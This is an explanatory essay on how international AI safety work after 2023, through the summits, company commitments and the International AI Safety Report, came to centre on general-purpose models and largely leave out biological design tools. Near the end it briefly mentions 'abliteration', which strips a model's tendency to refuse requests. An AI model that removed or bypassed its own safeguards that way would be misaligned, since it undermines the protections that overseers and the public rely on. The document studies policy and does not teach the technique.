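# How international AI safety efforts came to concentrate on general-purpose models after 2023

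## General-purpose AI, narrow AI and the starting point in 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. They warned of particular risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and from some narrow AI, meaning AI that does one job or a few very similar ones. The company pledges, scientific reports and government tests that followed have dealt mostly with general-purpose models. Protein-design software and similar tools have received far less attention, even though biotechnology was one of the two fields the countries singled out for special concern.

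### What the terms mean

ChatGPT and RFdiffusion illustrate the difference between general-purpose and narrow AI. ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, built on large language models, which learn mainly from text and produce text and code. A user can ask it to summarise a contract, fix a program, translate a letter or explain what a protein does. RFdiffusion, which Joseph Watson and colleagues published in 2023, generates designs for new proteins. A biologist specifies features that the protein should have, and the model proposes structures. It cannot summarise a contract because it does not take requests in ordinary language.

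*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) follows the International AI Safety Report in using "general-purpose AI" for systems, such as ChatGPT, that "can perform or can be adapted to perform a wide range of tasks". This includes a model that does only a few things today but that a developer could retrain for many others. In the glossary to *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the summit, the UK government gave chess programs and sentiment analysis (judging whether a piece of text is positive or negative) as examples of narrow AI. Elsewhere it added that what a narrow system learns from one task does not automatically carry over to another.

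These definitions depend on how many tasks an AI system can do, which works badly for biology. A biological foundation model is a large model that learns from biological data and that researchers can adapt to many jobs, from predicting the structure of a molecule to designing a new one. Documents differ on whether these jobs count as a wide range of tasks or a narrow set because they all belong to one science. Here, a specialised tool means AI built for one field, however a government or scientific panel classifies it. RFdiffusion is a specialised tool, but whether it is also narrow depends on who classifies it.

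In the British usage that the summit spread, frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. GPT-4 was therefore a frontier model in 2023 but has long since stopped being one. The general-purpose requirement does not change over time, and it excludes a protein-design model even if that model outperforms every rival, however much harm it could do.

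### The clause in the Declaration

The countries at Bletchley used "frontier" differently. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes it as highly capable general-purpose models and adds, between dashes, "as well as relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". It then sets the condition that the systems "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

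Read literally, this wording makes some narrow AI part of the frontier. It is unclear whether the closing condition applies to the narrow systems, and if it does, nobody explained what it would mean for RFdiffusion to match GPT-4. The drafters presumably had in mind a tool that leads its own field. They did not define "relevant" or "specific", or give anyone the job of deciding which tools qualify.

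The countries resolved to cooperate more closely on the risks of frontier AI, to build a shared scientific understanding of them, and to develop risk-based policies at home, including evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. They also backed an international research network on frontier AI safety. These commitments all refer to "frontier AI" and don't mention "narrow AI" again. A government could therefore cite the definition as a mandate to work on biological tools, or take "frontier AI" in its usual sense and leave them out without breaking a promise. The commitments were loose for chatbots too, since the countries allowed for differences in national circumstances and none of them undertook in the Declaration itself to test any particular system.

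At a smaller meeting the next day, ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is about frontier AI throughout and does not mention narrow AI. The named participants included no university laboratories or biotechnology firms, although Google DeepMind had built AlphaFold, the best-known protein model.

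The first day's discussions had the same focus. One of the eight roundtables covered misuse, including biosecurity. In a summary included in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), its chair attributes the present danger to "GPT4 and equivalents", which made attacks slightly easier for unsophisticated people. The summary does not mention protein design tools.

### An emphasis that was already there

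Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government set out its scope in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide published on 25 September. The scope was frontier general-purpose AI and, in some cases, narrow AI with dangerous capabilities. Officials included narrow AI because they could not know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, and because a general model might use narrow ones as tools. But they also wrote that the summit would focus on frontier AI, and they expected narrow systems to matter only "in a small number of cases".

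In the discussion paper, published a month later on 25 October, officials defined frontier AI as general-purpose. They left out "powerful narrow AI systems like AlphaGo, AlphaFold or DALL·E 3", which respectively play Go, predict protein structures and generate images, because, they said, such systems "cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks" as frontier models. This definition was narrower than the scope of the summit, which a diagram in the same paper shows as including dangerous narrow AI, such as models for bioengineering.

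In their pages on misuse, the UK government's officials named the biological tools AlphaFold2 and RFdiffusion, and observed that developers often release such tools as open source, which makes safeguards hard to apply. But they discussed these tools in connection with chatbots, on the grounds that a frontier model could operate a specialised tool and make it easier for others to use. That is a real concern, but it does not cover what a trained biologist could do with RFdiffusion alone.

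The emphasis on general-purpose models is older than the Declaration, and the countries briefly pushed against it by including narrow AI in the definition of frontier AI. The idea that international efforts narrowed after 2023 therefore needs some qualification. The question is why including narrow AI had so little effect.

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed that the government's guide to the summit kept a place for narrow systems. In the weeks before the summit, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* described it as dealing only with frontier AI. The loudest objections concerned types of harm. The law firm Bristows reported in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023) that critics in the machine learning community thought talk of catastrophe distracted from bias, misinformation and intellectual property. The government replied that other international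 bodies and national regulators were already handling those issues. Both sides were arguing about which harms to discuss, and they neglected the question of which kinds of AI could cause the catastrophic ones.

### From Bletchley to 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: The Bletchley summit. Britain turns its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) its remit includes narrow AI with a high potential for harm. The countries also back a scientific report, to which the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) gives a "narrowly defined scope": frontier AI models.
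- 9 February 2024: The AI Safety Institute (2024) explains how it selects models for testing. It still counts highly capable narrow models as advanced AI.
- May 2024: The second summit, in Seoul. Companies sign safety commitments with a footnote that confines them to general-purpose frontier AI, and governments agree to form a network of safety institutes. The interim edition of the scientific report comes out in the run-up, as the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) records.
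- 29 January 2025: The first full International AI Safety Report, which the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) introduces as "a report about general-purpose AI".
- February 2025: The third summit, in Paris. On 14 February the UK institute changes its name to the AI Security Institute.
- 3 February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appears shortly before a summit in India.
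- July 2026: The second Singapore Consensus, the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio and colleagues adopt the general-purpose definition and add that "narrow systems such as self-driving cars are therefore out of scope".

The "therefore" in the last entry indicates that by 2026 narrow AI could be excluded by definition, without a separate argument about its risks.

### Four explanations and the traces they should leave

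Four explanations for this pattern are plausible, and more than one may be true. Each implies different evidence in the documentary record, so they can be checked.

The scope may reflect a considered judgement about where the danger lies. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and several policy organisations published a respectable case for that judgement in July 2023, which Bristows summarises. A general-purpose model reaches the public through chatbots, programming interfaces and open release, and other firms then build it into many products, some of them safety-critical, so a dangerous ability can spread widely. If officials acted on a principle like this one, they should have stated it, kept to it from year to year and applied it consistently to borderline systems. Image generators and biological foundation models are better tests of this than chess programs, which everybody agrees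 are narrow. British officials called DALL·E 3 narrow in October 2023, but Bengio and colleagues list it as general-purpose in 2026. Different people wrote the two documents, so this does not prove inconsistency, but it does suggest that no settled rule passed from the summit to the Report. A principled case for excluding narrow AI would also need to answer the government's own argument of September 2023 that nobody could know how narrow the riskiest systems would be.

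Limited capacity is a more mundane possible explanation. Testing takes skilled people, computing power and time, and the UK institute began with a deadline to have its evaluations ready for models due out in 2024. An overstretched body might keep narrow AI in its official remit but never get to it. If so, its staff would complain of shortages, and it would start testing specialised tools as its budget grew. If an institute's funding rose steeply and all of the increase went on testing more chatbots, that would be evidence against this explanation. The explanation is incomplete in any case, because a shortage accounts for leaving something out but not for the decision to drop protein models before a sixth or seventh chatbot.

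Companies may also have influenced the focus on general-purpose models. The UK government acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI built on those of "various civil society and corporate actors", and Bristows traced much of the summit's focus to the July 2023 paper, whose definition leaves out narrow models. If industry influence explains the focus, a developer's definition or proposal should come first, followed by a similar official text that omits narrow AI because the developer did. Shared wording proves little by itself, since officials who are new to a technical subject borrow vocabulary from whoever has it. The events of autumn 2023 also fit badly with plain copying, because the government adopted a general-purpose definition but then added some narrow AI to the summit's scope. Influence could instead have worked through access. The UK government wrote that the institute's research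 would depend on access to frontier systems, which the leading companies had volunteered.

The last explanation is that specialised tools are harder to evaluate. A tester can put the same questions to every chatbot and score the answers, but finding out whether a protein designed with RFdiffusion works usually means making it in a laboratory. If this difficulty kept such tools out, there should be evidence of attempts that ran into it, such as pilot tests that stopped early, methods that changed halfway or plans that were scaled back between announcement and publication. Officials may have foreseen the difficulty and never started, but then a planning document should mention it. Where there is neither an attempt nor a mention, difficulty is probably not the reason.

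## The Seoul commitments and later company pledges

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about severe risks from AI. Companies had agreed at Bletchley to collaborate with governments on testing, and in Seoul they took on duties of their own. The Seoul definition of frontier AI left out the narrow AI that countries had included at Bletchley six months earlier.

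The sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasized their geographic spread, which included Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. All sixteen, however, developed large language models. Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, when the government updated the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as the chipmaker NVIDIA, the coding company Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

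### What the companies promised

The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

Most of the substantive commitments fall under the outcome on managing risk. Each company agrees to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to give examples of what would cross them. It agrees to explain which safeguards will keep the model below those thresholds and what it will do if those safeguards fail. In the extreme case, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

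On accountability, the companies promise to assign people and money to this work and to keep their internal rules under review. On transparency, they promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments. They may withhold details that would increase the risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would harm them more than it benefited society, but they should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also agree to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models.

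Each company was to show all this by publishing a safety framework, a document linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards, before the February 2025 summit in France. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, lists twelve companies that had published such a document by December 2025, all of which had signed the commitments in Seoul or joined later. Ten months after the deadline, the list did not include IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax or 01.AI.

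### The footnote and the Bletchley clause

In a footnote, the companies limit all these promises to "frontier AI models or systems only". They define frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that are highly capable, handle "a wide variety of tasks" and "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do.

That last sentence matters because several of the promises don't contain the word "frontier", including the one not to develop or deploy "a model or system at all" if its risks stay too high. Without that sentence, a campaigner could have held Google to that promise for any model it built. The table compares the footnote with the definition in the Bletchley Declaration.

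| Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "highly capable general-purpose AI models" | "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" | Adds systems, meaning a model together with the software and tools around it |
| "including foundation models" | No equivalent | Small, since a general-purpose foundation model still qualifies |
| "could perform a wide variety of tasks" | "can perform a wide variety of tasks" | Perhaps a slightly stricter test of breadth |
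| "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" | No equivalent | Removes narrow AI |
| "today's most advanced models" | "the most advanced models" | Makes it clearer that the standard rises as models improve |
| No equivalent | "frontier AI models or systems only" | Stops any promise from applying to other AI |

Covering systems as well as models broadens the scope a little, which matters for biology. A protein-design tool on its own is not covered, but if a company connects its chatbot to one, the combination is a general-purpose system, and the company has to consider what a user could do with it. British officials had worried about this case in 2023.

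The most important change was the loss of the clause on narrow AI. Under the Bletchley definition, general-purpose models qualified by being broad and advanced, while narrow models qualified partly by being able to cause harm. No other part of the definition referred to harm, so without the clause, people applying it had no reason to consider how dangerous a model was before excluding it.

The Seoul wording repeats, almost unchanged, the definition in the British discussion paper of October 2023, and leaves out the specialised tools that the Bletchley countries had added. Neither the companies in the commitments nor the British officials in their press release explained why. The reason may have been innocent, since the signatories were language-model developers making promises about their main products, and the drafters may have thought that protein models were for others to deal with. If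 the omission instead reflected a judgement that specialised tools were less dangerous, nobody stated it there, though it was the natural place to do so.

### A university's protein-design model

Suppose a university laboratory trains the world's best protein-design model and puts it online for anyone to download, and biosecurity specialists are uneasy about it. The university has not signed the commitments, so they do not bind it, but it wants to follow them anyway. Its lawyer reads the footnote to find out what it would have to do.

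A protein-design model that leads its field could reasonably be called "highly capable", since the companies did not say how to measure capability. But it is not "general-purpose" in the ordinary sense, because it only turns descriptions of proteins into designs.

The footnote contains no standard for judging what counts as "a wide variety of tasks." A single protein-design model can design proteins that stick to a chosen target, proteins that assemble into symmetrical shapes, and parts of enzymes, and with some retraining it could do more. That is a wide variety by the standards of protein science, but not by those of a general-purpose chatbot. A large biological foundation model would have an even stronger claim to meet the definition.

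Even if the lawyer concedes the point, the model must still "match or exceed" the most advanced models, which in May 2024 were systems such as GPT-4. The protein model could not do anything that GPT-4 was good at, and the companies, like the countries at Bletchley, did not say that leading one's own field was enough. So the model probably fails the "general-purpose" condition, and it would have two more conditions to meet if it passed. The laboratory would not have to assess the model's risks or set thresholds, and it could publish the model without a safety framework.

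Under the Bletchley definition, the lawyer could have agreed at once that the model was narrow. The argument would then have been about whether the model was "relevant" and could cause harm, so the laboratory would at least have had to discuss the danger.

### What the ministers agreed the next day

Governments can make rules for universities, which were never likely to join a company pledge. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union set out their own position in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

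The ministers wrote that it was imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", including those of current as well as frontier models. That would cover a protein-design model, but they followed it with general principles, such as transparency and human oversight, and encouraged developers to assess and reduce harm. In the more concrete paragraphs, which concern frontier AI, they recognised their role in setting up ways to manage the risks of frontier models and in promoting outside evaluations of those that could pose severe risks.

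In one of these paragraphs, the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's potential ability "to meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The natural reading is that they meant only frontier models. Although the sentence refers to a "model or system", it begins by recognising that "such severe risks" could arise, and the sentence before it is about assessing frontier models. British officials read it that way on the same day, when the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* attributed the danger to a "potential frontier AI capability".

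The ministers did not define frontier AI, however, and they welcomed the work begun at Bletchley. A government that wanted to include biological tools could have argued that the Bletchley definition, with its clause on narrow AI, still applied, but the ministers' plans gave that argument little support. The ministers planned to spend the following months working with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds for severe risk from frontier models, with proposals ready before the French summit. They made no similar plan for specialised tools. This left a gap, particularly for biological weapons, between the risk the ministers named and the AI they intended to examine.

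### When a signatory builds the biology model

Some signatories build specialised biology models themselves, which is a harder case than the university example. Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold, and Meta's researchers released a family of protein models called ESM before the Seoul summit. NVIDIA worked with the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, on Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA. The two announced it in February 2025, the same month NVIDIA's signature became public.

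The Seoul commitments apply to certain models rather than to everything a signatory makes. Google has committed to assess the risks of its Gemini chatbots but, on the usual reading, not those of AlphaFold. Evo 2 is a more debatable case because it is a foundation model with many uses within biology. A company could also cover more than the footnote requires, so the scope depends partly on its own safety framework.

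Eleven of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared list biological threats, usually under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The exception is Cohere's framework, which covers risks such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. This fits the view of Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who said at the time of the Seoul summit that misinformation, data security and bias were among the most pressing concerns.

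But many of the biological thresholds make sense only for a model that converses. Amazon's is met when a model can give "expert-level, interactive instruction" to a non-expert. xAI measures how often its model answers prohibited questions about biology and chemistry, and aims for fewer than one in twenty. A protein-design model would meet that target because it does not answer questions. At Microsoft's lowest risk level, a model either does not respond to questions about CBRN attacks or repeats public information. These rules are sensible for chatbots, but a specialised tool could be dangerous without triggering any of them.

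Other thresholds would fit a biology model if the company chose to apply them. Google DeepMind's threshold for CBRN weapons depends on uplift, the extra help that a model gives to someone with low or medium resources, and one could in principle assess AlphaFold for this. However, Google DeepMind describes its thresholds as levels at which "frontier AI models or systems" may pose a heightened risk, and the passages that METR quotes mention no biological model. The company may well review AlphaFold under other internal rules, but this wording does not commit it to reviewing AlphaFold under the framework.

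The mismatch is clearer in Meta's framework. Several of its biological scenarios involve highly skilled and well-funded groups, including one that speeds up the development of a new agent. Such groups could make the most use of a specialised design tool. Yet Meta sets its thresholds by how far "frontier AI" would uniquely enable such a scenario. If the term has the same meaning as in the Seoul commitments, the thresholds exclude Meta's protein models, even though those models might contribute to a harm the framework describes.

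NVIDIA comes closest to covering its own biology models. METR notes that NVIDIA, like Cohere, emphasizes the risks of particular fields more than most companies do. NVIDIA's scheme assigns a risk category based on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy, so a reviewer could hardly ignore that a model was built to design proteins or DNA. But METR does not list NVIDIA among the nine companies whose frameworks contain capability thresholds. NVIDIA could therefore assess Evo 2 under this scheme without any published threshold that would require it to act.

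G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is the only company METR quotes by name on specialised biological tools. G42 said there was "less prior research" on evaluating and reducing the risks of biological design tools, but that it was critical to develop measures for them over time, though it set no date. The passage supports the explanation that specialised tools are harder to evaluate, because a signatory gave that as a problem in writing. It also counts against the explanation that the footnote was a real obstacle, since G42 had signed the same text and wrote about the tools anyway.

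Companies have also applied the word "frontier" to models built for their own field. Magic, which builds AI for programmers, refers to its "frontier coding models" and promised to test them for dangerous capabilities, potentially including help with biological weapons. Coding models can usually do much else, and Magic's promise shows that a safety framework can cover a model sold for a single purpose.

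Lawmakers have since made some safety work on general-purpose models compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for their "frontier models", and the European Union's code of practice covers general-purpose AI. Companies that voluntarily limited their commitments to such models now have less reason to change that scope.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The summits moved away from severe risks. According to *From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of the summit process, the 2025 Paris meeting broadened the agenda to sustainability, the public interest and access to infrastructure. India's meeting in February 2026 continued in that direction, focusing mainly on adoption and development.

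In New Delhi on 19 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers among the signatories. According to the Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’*, the companies will publish statistics on how people use their AI, drawn from anonymous data, before the next summit. They will also test how well their systems work in different languages and cultural settings, and may choose which tests to run and which systems to test.

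The title of these commitments includes "Frontier AI", but the Millennium Post reports no definition of the term, and the promises refer simply to "AI systems". "Frontier AI" seems to have become a label for a group of companies. Vaishnaw spoke of "leading frontier AI companies" separately from India's own innovators, who were making the same promises. Read literally, "AI systems" could include a protein-design model, but a promise to test such a model in Hindi or Swahili would make no sense.

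The promises don't cover weapons or other severe risks, whether from biological tools or general-purpose models, so leaving out biological tools made no practical difference. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that risks from child safety to loss of control came up urgently in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more forgiving and thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

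### The Paris Call, November 2026

Severe risks returned to the agenda on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments, companies and researchers that produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Paris Call names the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating "frontier models" and managing their risks, with particular attention to misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains" and to loss of control. Developers of frontier models agree to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and have ways of shutting a model down.

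The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not define "frontier models". Since it cites Seoul, the most obvious definition is the one in the Seoul footnote, which would again exclude biological tools. But some of the signatures suggest a looser use of the term. The ten companies that signed include Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. Three years earlier, British officials had classed the image generator DALL·E 3 as narrow. Either these two companies regard their products as frontier models, or they signed a declaration that commits them to little. If an image generator can count as a frontier model, it is harder to exclude a large biological model for its narrowness alone.

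One of the promises still fits biology poorly. Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which strips out a model's tendency to refuse requests. This is a serious problem for chatbots with open weights, but a typical protein-design tool has no refusals to strip out because it accepts any input in the right format.

The Call is also limited by who signed it. The Canadian list had six governments, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, had nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Japanese company Sakana AI was on the first list but not the second. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that there were no shared limits on risk. NVIDIA was on neither list.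 Google, Meta and NVIDIA were the three Seoul signatories with the best-known biology models, so a broader definition would not have bound any of them.

Governments that did sign have some room to go further. The signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise "across the model lifecycle", and that sentence is not limited to frontier models. A country could write a standard for biological models and cite the Paris Call in support.

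## The International AI Safety Report

The companies at Seoul did not explain why they had left out narrow AI, but a group of scientists who made a similar choice that month did. The countries at Bletchley had agreed to support a report on AI safety research, which the UK government commissioned. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, became its chair. In a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, he named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the inspiration. His group would summarise the research for governments and make no policy recommendations.

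### Reasons for leaving out narrow AI

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio et al., 2024) gave three reasons for concentrating on advanced general-purpose AI. The group had a "limited timeframe" for writing, general-purpose AI was progressing fastest, and researchers had studied its risks less and understood them less well. The group did have little time, only about six months.

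The International AI Safety Report said that narrow AI "can also be highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective", giving biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations as examples. It used evidence about narrow systems throughout. It also mentioned military uses such as autonomous weapons, but left them to "other fora".

The 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), kept this passage almost word for word, including the references to rapid progress and poorly understood risks, but dropped the reference to time. Its executive summary added that companies had deployed general-purpose AI widely, for both consumers and businesses. The contributors had not yet decided the scope of any future edition.

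Of the three original reasons for excluding narrow AI, only the shortage of time gave readers grounds to expect that a later report would cover it. By January 2025 the group had grown from 75 contributors to 96 and had worked for another eight months. It used some of this extra capacity to discuss new topics, such as open-weight models, and to make the report more useful to policymakers, but it still excluded narrow AI. Limited capacity may explain the choice in May 2024, but it is a weaker explanation for January 2025.

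The other two reasons justify excluding some kinds of narrow AI better than others. Researchers have studied biased hiring software for years, and many countries have regulators for cars and medical devices, so a scientific panel with limited space could reasonably leave those subjects to others. But the potential misuse of protein-design software is a newer subject, and no comparable regulator is responsible for it. If the aim was to study fast-moving technology with poorly understood risks, biological tools should have been a high priority.

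The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, covers AI "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". Its scope statement and introduction neither mention narrow AI nor explain why it is excluded. The report quotes the Bletchley Declaration's warning that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", but leaves out the rest of the sentence, in which the countries counted some narrow AI as part of the frontier. The omission was probably not deliberate, since Bengio and colleagues were using the quotation to justify a focus on certain risks. Still, a policymaker who knew the Declaration only from this page would not learn that it covered narrow AI.

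### How far the definition stretches

The International AI Safety Report defines general-purpose AI much more broadly than the term suggests. The 2025 edition (Bengio et al.) gives the fullest definition, in three steps.

The International AI Safety Report defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Adapting a model includes training it further on a smaller dataset, writing special prompts for it, and building it into a larger system. The tasks may all be in one field, such as structural biology, provided they are "sufficiently distinct". A model still counts as general-purpose if it is later adapted to a narrower set of tasks.

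Next, they consider the system, which is general-purpose if it uses a general-purpose model, as ChatGPT does.

Finally, the International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI that is at least as capable as the most advanced systems at the time. The table applies the first two steps to seven systems.

| System | What it does | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Converses, writes text and code | General-purpose | It runs on a general-purpose model |
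| DALL·E 3 | Makes images from text | General-purpose | The writers list it, although it only makes images |
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules | General-purpose | It has several distinct uses within biology |
| RFdiffusion | Designs proteins | Probably general-purpose | Whether designing binders, symmetrical assemblies and parts of enzymes are "sufficiently distinct" tasks |
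| A chess program | Plays chess | Narrow | It has one task |
| A hiring tool trained from scratch | Ranks job applicants | Narrow | It has one task |
| A hiring tool adapted from GPT-4 | Ranks job applicants | General-purpose | Its parent model is general-purpose |

The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI moved quickly. Seven months after British officials had classed DALL·E 3 and AlphaFold as narrow, Bengio's interim report listed DALL·E 3 and AlphaFold 3 as examples of general-purpose AI. The change is easier to defend for AlphaFold, because the new version could handle more kinds of molecules than its predecessor, while DALL·E 3 was the same product both times. The officials had compared DALL·E 3's range of tasks with a frontier model's, whereas the interim report did not require a general-purpose model to handle more than one type of data.

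Under this definition, two hiring tools could rank the same applicants with the same bias, and only the one derived from GPT-4 would be general-purpose. There is some logic to this, because a flaw in a widely used model can spread to every product that developers build on it, but a model's ancestry is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. For example, a large protein model adapted to predict a single property of proteins is general-purpose, while an equally accurate predictor trained from scratch is narrow.

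The interim report's definition could also change the answer for the university in the Seoul example, whose lawyer had to decide whether a protein-design model was general-purpose. The UK government's web page for the report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, dates its publication to 17 May 2024, four days before the companies announced their commitments in Seoul. Both the report and the commitments refer to "a wide variety of tasks". The companies did not say whether tasks within a single science could qualify. According to the interim report, protein models meet the definition because they can predict how proteins fold, generate useful new ones and perform other protein-related tasks. The report would give the lawyer a good argument that the university's model was general-purpose.

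The 2025 edition also helps clarify the next condition by listing GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and AlphaFold 3 as examples of AI at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose systems. AlphaFold 3 does not generate text, so the comparison makes sense only if each model is judged within its own field. The report does not explain this, and the companies and ministers at Seoul had not adopted such a rule. But the rule would explain how a biology model could match GPT-4, one of the questions the Bletchley countries had left open.

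The 2026 edition is less consistent. Its first chapter begins by contrasting general-purpose AI with AI "specialised for one specific function or domain", but the table that follows lists four biology models as general-purpose: AlphaFold 3, Amplify, CellFM and Evo 2. Bengio and colleagues explain in the caption that a model trained to predict protein structures can also help predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design certain peptides (short chains of amino acids). Such a model is flexible, but it is still specialised for one domain, so listing it as general-purpose contradicts the chapter's opening distinction.

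Including these models was sensible, because a risk assessment that left out the most capable biology models would have an obvious gap. But it means that readers can no longer infer the Report's scope from the term "general-purpose AI". Many officials will think of chatbots and may not realise that the term also covers a model trained on DNA. Including these models also weakens the idea that a settled principle kept specialised tools out of international work, since the scientists closest to the question used nearly the same words as the Seoul companies but set a different boundary.

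### Fewer risks, but not fewer kinds of AI

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues said that they had narrowed the Report's scope. They narrowed the range of risks it covers, which is separate from the kinds of AI it covers. A report could cover every harm from chatbots, including biased answers and high electricity use, or only the worst disasters from any kind of AI.

Bengio described the interim report as concentrating on general-purpose AI while taking "a broad view on AI safety", from toxic output to loss of control. The interim report and the 2025 edition each had 13 sections on particular risks, while the 2026 edition has eight. The 2026 edition says in a footnote that it no longer addresses issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It also drops the separate sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and adds one on human autonomy.

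Bengio and colleagues explained this change better than their exclusion of narrow AI. They wanted to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the science is least developed there and so careful analysis is most useful. They also wanted to complement assessments of AI's wider effects, including the work of a new United Nations panel.

The 2026 edition has a section on manipulation but none on bias or copyright. Critics who thought the Bletchley summit too preoccupied with catastrophe have reason to be unhappy with that. The change matters much less for biological tools, because the report kept its section on biological and chemical weapons. Its list of biology models grew from one in the interim report to four. The "narrower scope" of 2026 is therefore not evidence that the scientists were turning away from specialised tools.

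The International AI Safety Report is somewhat unclear about where emerging risks come from. Its scope statement says they arise at the frontier of "AI capabilities", which could include a leading protein model, while its executive summary says they arise at the frontier of "general-purpose AI capabilities". The two versions may mean almost the same thing, because the report counts some biology models as general-purpose, but readers would need to study the table and its caption to see this.

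### What the 2026 edition says about biological tools

In their section on biological and chemical risks, Bengio and colleagues define biological tools as models trained on biological data to identify, categorise or design biological entities, and they define chemical tools similarly. They link these tools to general-purpose AI in two ways. Some, such as biological foundation models, are flexible enough to count as general-purpose AI themselves. Others are more specialised, but general-purpose AI agents can now operate them, which lets less skilled people use them by typing ordinary requests. British officials had made the second argument before the Bletchley summit. By 2026 such products existed, as developers were adding chat interfaces to biological design software.

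The report then goes beyond its own scope. After discussing foundation models, it says that experiments have shown the potential for similar risks with narrower chemical and biological tools. It thus clearly recognizes that narrow AI can contribute to one of the most severe harms it considers, whether or not a chatbot is involved.

The International AI Safety Report's main example of rapid progress is a study in which researchers used a biological foundation model to design a significantly modified virus, the first case of AI generating a design for a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria rather than people. The report also notes that designs from such tools often fail, so scientists still have to make and test them. It is unclear how much a chat interface adds to the danger, because there has been little research on the question.

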